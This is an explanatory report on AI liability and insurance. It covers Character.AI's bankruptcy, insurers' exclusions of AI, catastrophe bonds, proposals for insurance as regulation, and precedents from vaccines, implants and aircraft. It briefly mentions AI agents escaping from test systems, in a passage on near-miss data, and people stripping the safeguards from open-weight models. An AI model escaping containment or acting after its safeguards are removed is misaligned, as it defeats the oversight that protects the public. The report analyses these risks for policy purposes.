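Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It estimated both its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million, according to AiSeek's summary, *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion, and Google had paid $2.7 billion to license its technology two years earlier. Legal fees contributed to its collapse,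 but Harrison Dupré reports that it also cost more to run than it earned, so it might have failed without any lawsuits.

Disney offered $20 million for some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, offered $10 million for the app and its users' data through a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Character.AI tried to keep the investor's identity secret until a judge made it disclose it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). These offers set minimum prices for an auction. In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026). The court still has to approve the sale.

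If Disney's purchase also goes ahead, the two sales will raise about $52 million. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with collateral normally collect first, followed by the lawyers and advisers who run the case and then by employees with unpaid wages. People the company injured rank below them, alongside its suppliers. Suppose the higher-ranking creditors take $12 million and everyone else is owed $80 million. The others then receive 50 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim gets $5 million. The actual shares will depend on debts the court has yet to settle.

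Families who received their settlement money well before the bankruptcy will normally keep it. Google joined the settlement with Setzer's family, so some of that money may have come from a company that can easily pay. People who discover an injury later could recover much less. Buyers in these auctions usually take the assets free of old claims, so a late claimant can pursue only what is left of the bankrupt company.

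The sale also set creditors' interests against users' interests. Character.AI holds chat logs from about 21 million accounts, at least 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to selling this data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, urged the court to stop the sale until it knew whether the company had any right to collect the data. The company now says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Limiting the sale protects users' privacy but can leave less money for creditors, including any users the company injured.

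Character.AI shows that a company's valuation may far exceed the money available to victims. At $10 million a death, the $52 million available would compensate the families of five people and leave little for anyone else. Compulsory insurance would have helped, because an insurer can still pay after its customer fails. Even a $50 million policy, about the most that specialist AI insurers now sell to one customer, would have roughly doubled the amount available.

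The case is much weaker evidence about the largest developers. Anthropic's cash was more than a thousand times Character.AI's assets, and Mowshowitz calculates that in the first half of 2026 its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. It would take thousands of lawsuits over individual deaths to bankrupt a company like that.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

Most ordinary business insurance was written before generative AI became common, and insurers generally accept that it covers AI. CSIS expects that to change as companies renew their policies. More than 60 American insurers filed for permission to exclude AI in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, has published an exclusion for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability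 policies from 1 January 2026.

Some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a patient sued a clinic over a wrong diagnosis and alleged that AI had made it, the insurer might refuse to pay even if the clinic had used no AI.

Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not use it. AIG, for example, has permission but has said that it has no current plans to use it. Ordinary liability policies also still offer cover for injuries and physical damage caused by defective AI, at least for now. Cover for other AI risks has large gaps. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. It found that insurers excluded 90 of the 112 combinations, offered limited cover for nine and covered 13.

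CSIS gives several reasons for the retreat. One is that insurers can't estimate a typical loss. An Air Canada chatbot's mistake cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, whereas Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Another is that insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million fire, and the fires are unrelated, an insurer will pay out about $100 million almost every year. If all 10,000 use the same AI model, and each year it has a 1% chance of a flaw that costs each of them $1 million, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the flaw occurs.

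A few specialists, though, do offer AI cover. CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Munich Re tested an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. Armilla AI, Testudo Global and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) specialise in AI. Their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million for each customer, so a frontier developer would need at least 2,000 of the largest policies to cover a $100 billion accident.

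### Self-insurance and catastrophe bonds

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves. Some companies reserve investors' money for damages, according to EconoFact. Others set up a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber risks and other internet-related claims. OpenAI said it had no captive but was looking at different ways to structure its insurance.

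A captive adds no money of its own. If a developer with $10 billion puts $1 billion into one, victims can still collect only $10 billion. The captive might help them if the developer went bankrupt and the law kept the $1 billion out of other creditors' reach. A captive can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but reinsurers are also reluctant to cover AI.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside money. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of them. The buyers' money goes into a trust, and the developer pays them $40 million a year on top of what the trust earns from safe investments. If an AI accident of a specified kind happens within three years, the trust pays the victims and the buyers lose their money. If not, the buyers get it back. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Because the money is in the trust before the accident, victims can be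 paid even if the developer or an insurer is bankrupt.

Buyers would want a high return for a risk that nobody knows how to measure. If the chance of an accident were 0.5% a year, they would expect to lose $5 million a year, an eighth of what the developer paid them. They might still refuse, because an AI catastrophe could also make the shares they own crash. Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because a storm in Florida has little effect on the stock market.

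The bonds would also have to define an accident precisely. A trust that paid out whenever a model's failure caused at least $1 billion in damage might spend years in court over whether the model caused the damage. Bondholders are poorly placed to make a developer safer, because there may be hundreds of them, none with a large enough stake to justify sending engineers to inspect the company. A careful developer could offer buyers a lower return only if someone they trusted had checked its work.

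### When insurance makes firms safer

Insurance can make a firm less careful. In the accident model, an uninsured developer that has $10 billion and could cause a $10 billion accident spends $35 million on care, and the risk of an accident is 0.5%. If an insurer covers half the loss for a fixed premium and never checks what the developer does, the developer can lose only $5 billion in an accident. It then spends nothing on care, and the risk doubles to 1%.

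Insurance reduces harm only if insurers improve safety by more than their cover weakens it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, Trout asks when that happens. Besides the inspections, research and lobbying already described, insurers can charge careful customers less, make customers pay part of each loss or refuse cover.

Trout first considers how badly firms would behave without insurance. If liability and competition already made them take the right amount of care, an insurer could not improve matters and might make them worse. An insurer could help more where limited assets, expected bailouts, overconfidence or competition weaken firms' incentives to take care. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it might delay a release for more testing and that this could hurt its competitive position.

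He finds the least room for improvement in small accidents that harm a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and the most in catastrophes that harm people other than its customers. An insurer could therefore do more good by covering a developer against an attack on the power grid than against bad advice from its chatbot, although bad advice is much easier to insure.

Whether insurers would make AI developers safer depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and how the market works. Insurers competing for customers may set their premiums too low, and sceptics have documented cases where this happened. Trout would therefore require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns, that covered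 only that developer, because nobody outside the company would then have a reason to check its work.

The amount of cover matters as well. Suppose a developer with $10 billion could cause a $100 billion accident and had to buy a policy like OpenAI's, with a $300 million limit. Even if the insurer could set the premium according to exactly how careful the developer was, the developer would increase its spending on care only from about $35 million to $36 million. The insurer would expect to pay about $1.5 million in claims, which would not leave much for inspections. If the policy covered the whole $100 billion, the developer would spend $150 million on care. At today's limits, insurers have too little at stake to regulate catastrophic risk, however capable they are of doing so.

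AIUC, where Trout works, could gain customers if developers had to buy insurance. He reports that it did not fund the paper; the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research. Kvist and Dattani, his co-authors on the proposal for a mutual, co-founded AIUC. CSIS's account of insurers' limited capacity relies partly on Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker that arranged OpenAI's cover. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to their reasoning, which anyone can check, than to their confidence that insurers will do the job well.

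### What happened with cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers will make AI safer. They draw on lessons from cybersecurity in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). In a later article, which Trout quotes in a reply published by LawAI, they predicted that insurers were "unlikely to price coverage" in ways that would encourage AI firms to reduce their risks.

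Cyber insurance gives them a strong precedent. Insurers struggled to set premiums in the 2010s because they had few past attacks to learn from, and some lost a lot of money. According to Semafor, they responded by charging more, covering less and using better data. These changes protected insurers' profits, but only some would give customers a reason to improve their security. As with airlines, a premium that follows the whole industry's losses does little to reward a careful customer.

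CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, and says that insurers never developed a reliable way to verify their customers' security. But it also says that insurers decided what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, because companies had to meet their requirements to get cover. For example, an insurer may require customers to say that they train staff to spot fraudulent emails, without ever finding out whether the training works. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

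AI catastrophes are harder to price than cyberattacks, which happen often enough to produce data. But frontier developers should be easier to monitor because there are so few of them. A cyber insurer may have thousands of customers and can't send engineers to each one. An insurer of frontier developers could keep a team at every company, more like the nuclear insurers that inspect American reactors.

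The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Trout accepts that success "will require many pieces to come together" and does not expect it without new laws. Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction seems right for the insurance that exists today. Trout's scheme might do better, but no one has tried it on AI, and his best example, nuclear power, also has a strong regulator.

### What insurers would need

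Insurers need records of past losses to set a premium, and they have a growing number for everyday AI harms. CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in 2025, and Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents that year, up 55% from 2024. Insurers can use those records to help price a chatbot's mistakes, but not to estimate how often a model will help someone attack a power grid.

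Data on near misses could partly fill the gap. CSIS has proposed a database of AI incidents modeled on the confidential national system to which airline crews report hazards. An insurer that knew how often agents escaped from test systems, and what stopped them, could estimate the chance of a disastrous escape without waiting for one. For now, insurers would have to rely mainly on what developers choose to disclose.

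The second requirement is an independent check on the customer. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 people working in that market. It found that most of their answers rested on opinion because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to check customers against agreed standards, which have yet to be written.

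Outside evaluators have started to get better access to the largest developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. The companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish, and the evaluators do not work for insurers. But an insurer could require this kind of access, without redactions, before selling a policy.

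Finally, an insurer must be able to charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it. Munich Re can do this with the mortgage tool because it tested the tool and the possible losses are small enough to insure. Beazley, another insurer, asks customers how they manage AI before it covers them, though how far it can rely on their answers depends on how well it can check them. An insurer has much less bargaining power with a frontier developer, because a developer that dislikes the inspections or the price can go without insurance unless the law requires it.

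## Whether liability slows innovation and deployment

A developer that must insure against accidents, or pay for them, will charge more for its models and may keep some off the market. Liability also makes safer designs more profitable, so it can speed up some kinds of innovation while slowing others.

### Two opposed effects

Suppose a medical device costs $100 to make and does an average of $10 of harm to each patient. If the maker is liable, it charges $110. In the model in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010), patients who understand the risk buy as much as before, because they expect to get the extra $10 back on average in damages. Patients who overlook the risk buy less at the higher price, which is useful because they were buying too much. But if lawyers and courts cost another $10 per patient, the price rises to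 $120, and some people who would have benefited go without.

Lawsuits can also push a firm to replace a dangerous product sooner. Galasso and Luo explain in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) that lawsuits make the old product less profitable and buyers more willing to pay for a safer one. But lawsuits can discourage replacement too, because they use up money and managers' time, and because a redesign may help convince a jury that the old version was defective.

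Slower deployment is a loss only if the product would have done more good than harm. Two hypothetical AI releases would each do $50 million of expected harm to strangers.

| Release | Developer's profit before damages | Benefits to others | Expected harm to others | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery model | $30 million | $100 million | $50 million | Gain of $80 million |
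| Agent prone to hacking | $30 million | $10 million | $50 million | Loss of $10 million |

A fully liable developer would lose $20 million on either release, so it would hold both back. Liability is meant to prevent releases like the agent, but holding back the drug model would cost society $80 million, because the developer pays for all the harm but can't charge for most of the benefit. A cap that halved expected damages to $25 million would lead the developer to release both, whereas a grant for drug discovery would lead it to release only the drug model.

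### Research spending and new products

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent $100 million on research spent about $115 million. At very high liability costs, liability reduced research spending. The effect was mostly on research into products rather than manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were trying to avoid claims over defective designs.

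The study compared different firms in the same period, so something else could explain the link. A company with many novel, hazardous products might do more research and also pay more for liability insurance. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo partly avoids this problem by following American states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Inventors there then patented fewer medical devices than inventors in other states, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries.

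Actual lawsuits seem to be more disruptive than the general risk of being sued. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits over a type of device, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new product of that type. Competitors selling that type of device also slowed down, but by less. Applications for other types of device didn't fall, and neither did patenting. Companies began introducing new products again soon after the lawsuits ended, and devices launched during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

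Companies facing lawsuits may have had worse products and less to launch, so the economists checked the result against changes in the law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that makers of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were protected from many state-law claims. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and the economists found the same link between litigation and fewer new products. The ruling resembles a demanding safe harbour because a company is protected only after a regulator has examined its device.

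### Medical implants

The clearest case of liability suppressing useful invention began in 1990, when Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt. Patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for them and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers then began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants, including heart valves and pacemakers.

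Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose failures could have discouraged inventors directly. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell at American firms relative to foreign ones, which could buy polymers elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the decline.

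Suppliers' own patenting didn't fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of their business. They lost little by leaving the implant market, but implant makers needed their polymers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The economists put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused.

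They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones and the harm is hard to predict. This is a concern for the nuclear-style proposals, which would make only the developer liable to victims. However, DuPont had little control over the design of a jaw implant, while an AI developer has much more control over what its model will do, so exempting the developer would remove a larger incentive to prevent harm.

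### Childhood vaccines

Lawsuits against the three makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, according to *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023). By 1986 only two DTP makers remained, and the polio and measles-mumps-rubella vaccines had one each. Congress passed a law that year to keep manufacturers in the market.

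The resulting compensation scheme began in October 1988. People injured by a covered vaccine must apply to it before they can sue, but they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. Applicants who reject the scheme's decision can still sue, on narrower grounds. By 2009 the scheme had paid out nearly $2.4 billion.

Economists can estimate the cost of the DTP lawsuits by comparing DTP with a similar vaccine that lacked the pertussis component and attracted few lawsuits. In 1975, the two vaccines cost 76 and 74 cents a dose. Philipson and colleagues report that by 1986, liability accounted for nearly 96% of DTP's price. From 1988 to 1995, DTP's pre-tax price fell by 34% after inflation, while the other vaccine's price rose slightly.

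Buyers saved less than this implies, because much of the cost moved into the tax. Lederle, one of the manufacturers, cut its price from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. With the $4.56 tax, a dose cost $9.97, only 13% less than in 1986.

The scheme seems to have increased supply but not research. Kim and colleagues compared four covered vaccines with vaccines outside the scheme from 1980 to 1995. Manufacturers distributed about 4 million more doses a year of each covered vaccine, but the scheme had no clear effect on the number of clinical trials. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for certain other vaccines, output rose by up to 20 million doses a year and manufacturers ran about three more trials for each. Both results depend on only four affected vaccines. They suggest that if legislators want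 more of a product that also benefits people who don't use it, paying for it may work better than limiting liability.

Liability was also only one reason manufacturers left. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, reported that the United States had 26 licensed vaccine makers in 1967 and 12 in 2002, fourteen years after the scheme began. They found that high fixed costs and competition drove companies out. Stricter FDA rules, stricter liability and government purchasing all spread from the mid-1960s, and the study couldn't separate their effects.

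Philipson and colleagues found no sign that vaccines introduced under the scheme were less safe than older ones. The evidence is limited, because it comes from voluntary reports that began only in 1990 and don't establish whether a vaccine caused the illness. The economists' explanation is that liability only raises the price if the FDA already requires more safety than liability would. American AI developers need no such approval to release a model, so the vaccine scheme is a poor precedent for shielding them from liability unless they are also put under a comparable regulator.

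### Small aircraft after 1994

American manufacturers shipped 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, the year Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Shipments then tripled to 2,816 in 2000, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). The timing suggests that the law helped. Cessna had stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in the 1980s and started again in 1996, and the experts GAO consulted rated the law the biggest cause of the recovery in manufacturing.

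They also credited a strong economy and a new way of sharing ownership of business jets. The earlier collapse also had several causes, including recessions, the loss of a tax credit and a glut of used aircraft.

Manufacturers blamed the collapse in production on liability costs of $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft built in 1987, but the collapse was itself partly responsible for those figures. Industry-wide claims and legal costs reached $210 million in 1986, many of them for aircraft sold years before. That total would have been less than $12,000 per aircraft if spread over 18,000 new aircraft, but it was $84,000 when spread over 2,500, roughly the number that AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) gives for 1985.

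The recovery was also much smaller than the industry had promised. Cessna alone had talked of more than 2,000 new piston aircraft a year, according to Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA*. All manufacturers together delivered 1,782 in 2025, according to AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025*. The average new piston aircraft also cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation, although manufacturers said this was partly because they were building more advanced models.

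One reason may be that the law did little to reduce the cost of building another aircraft. Manufacturers remained liable for a new aircraft's first 18 years, and at 5% interest, a dollar of damages due after that is worth at most 42 cents today. The larger benefit was relief from claims over old aircraft, which manufacturers would have faced whether or not they built new ones.

### Whether early airlines needed their cap

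The aircraft makers were an old industry, potentially liable for thousands of products they had already sold. The airlines of 1929 had few past accidents to pay for but a high risk of new ones. There were 45 deaths per 100 million passenger miles that year. If courts would have awarded $20,000 for each death, the $4,900 cap saved an airline about $6.80 per passenger on a thousand-mile journey. Fares were roughly 12 cents a mile, so paying in full would have added about 6% to a $120 ticket. That would have put off some passengers, but probably not enough to stop the industry growing. The greater danger was that a single crash could bankrupt a small airline. Insurance could have prevented the bankruptcy if the airline could buy enough.

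American domestic airlines had no treaty cap on their liability, and their traffic grew more than tenfold during the 1930s. American airlines' international traffic, much of it under the cap, grew severalfold. By 1954 Pan American, which flew international routes, and Trans World Airlines, which also had a large domestic network, were about equally profitable.

This shows little more than that air travel could grow quickly without a treaty cap. Governments subsidised both domestic and international routes through mail contracts. Domestic airlines competed with trains, and international ones with ships. Some domestic airlines were also protected by state laws that capped damages for any wrongful death. Massachusetts still had a $15,000 cap in the 1950s. Domestic passengers' families normally had to prove negligence, while the treaty made international airlines disprove it. International airlines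 might have struggled under that rule without a cap, even though domestic airlines managed without a treaty.

### What AI companies have done so far

The conduct of AI companies suggests that liability affects them but has not stopped the largest from growing. Character.AI restricted children's chats after a lawsuit, and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would limit its liability. Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warnings about liability. All three companies have operated mainly under fault-based law that courts have barely applied to AI, so their experience is weak evidence of how they would respond to uncapped strict liability.

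CSIS predicts that insurers' exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses treat anything they can't insure as forbidden. It doesn't measure how many projects have been delayed or cancelled, and it says the exclusions are currently "not much of a problem". Lawsuits over generative AI rose by 137% in 2024–25, yet CSIS still calls generative AI the most rapidly adopted technology in history. The prediction will be better tested when businesses renew their policies.

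Theory is also inconclusive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms. Making the supplier liable increases the return on safety spending, but it also raises costs, which shrinks the market and reduces the gain from making the product safer. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the accident costs. In one version of the paper's model, liability changes neither safety spending nor anyone's profits, because the supplier recovers the whole cost through higher fees.

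### Large developers, start-ups and open weights

A large developer can raise its fees only if its customers can afford them. Suppose it earns $5 million a year from start-ups that build surgical robots, and each year there is a 1% chance that a robot's failure will cost it $1 billion in damages. Its expected damages are $10 million a year, twice what it earns from the start-ups. If they can't pay another $5 million a year, the developer will probably stop supplying them, as the polymer companies did, even if the robots would save many lives. The lost revenue would be tiny for the developer, but the start-ups might have to close.

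Start-ups also have more trouble with insurance. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse suppliers that can't show they are insured. A company with billions of dollars may be able to reassure a hospital without a policy, but a start-up with $5 million can't. Some of the start-ups that fail for this reason would never have been able to pay for the harm they risked. Similarly, some small oil companies left the industry when Texas made them post bonds.

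Developers that give away their models' weights have no fee they can raise to cover liability costs, and they can't withdraw the copies if a model proves dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can monitor published weights centrally, and that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. The main way for these developers to avoid liability is therefore to withhold the weights.

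It is unclear how much society would lose from that. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open weights help researchers innovate and find flaws in models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) found few verifiable cases in which someone's changes to a model had caused concrete harm, though this may be because the link is hard to prove.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that the risk of an open release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other technology. Liability may make a developer pay for more than this added risk. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster with existing models, and a new open model raises this to 1.2%. The release adds $20 million a year in expected harm. But if attackers would use the new model in half of all such disasters, a developer liable for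 every attack made with its model would expect to pay $60 million a year.

Courts could correct this by excusing the developer when the attacker would have succeeded with another model. They would have to work out what the attacker could have done instead, and the excuse could also be too broad. If two developers published equally dangerous models in the same week, each could say that the attacker would have used the other's, and neither would pay.
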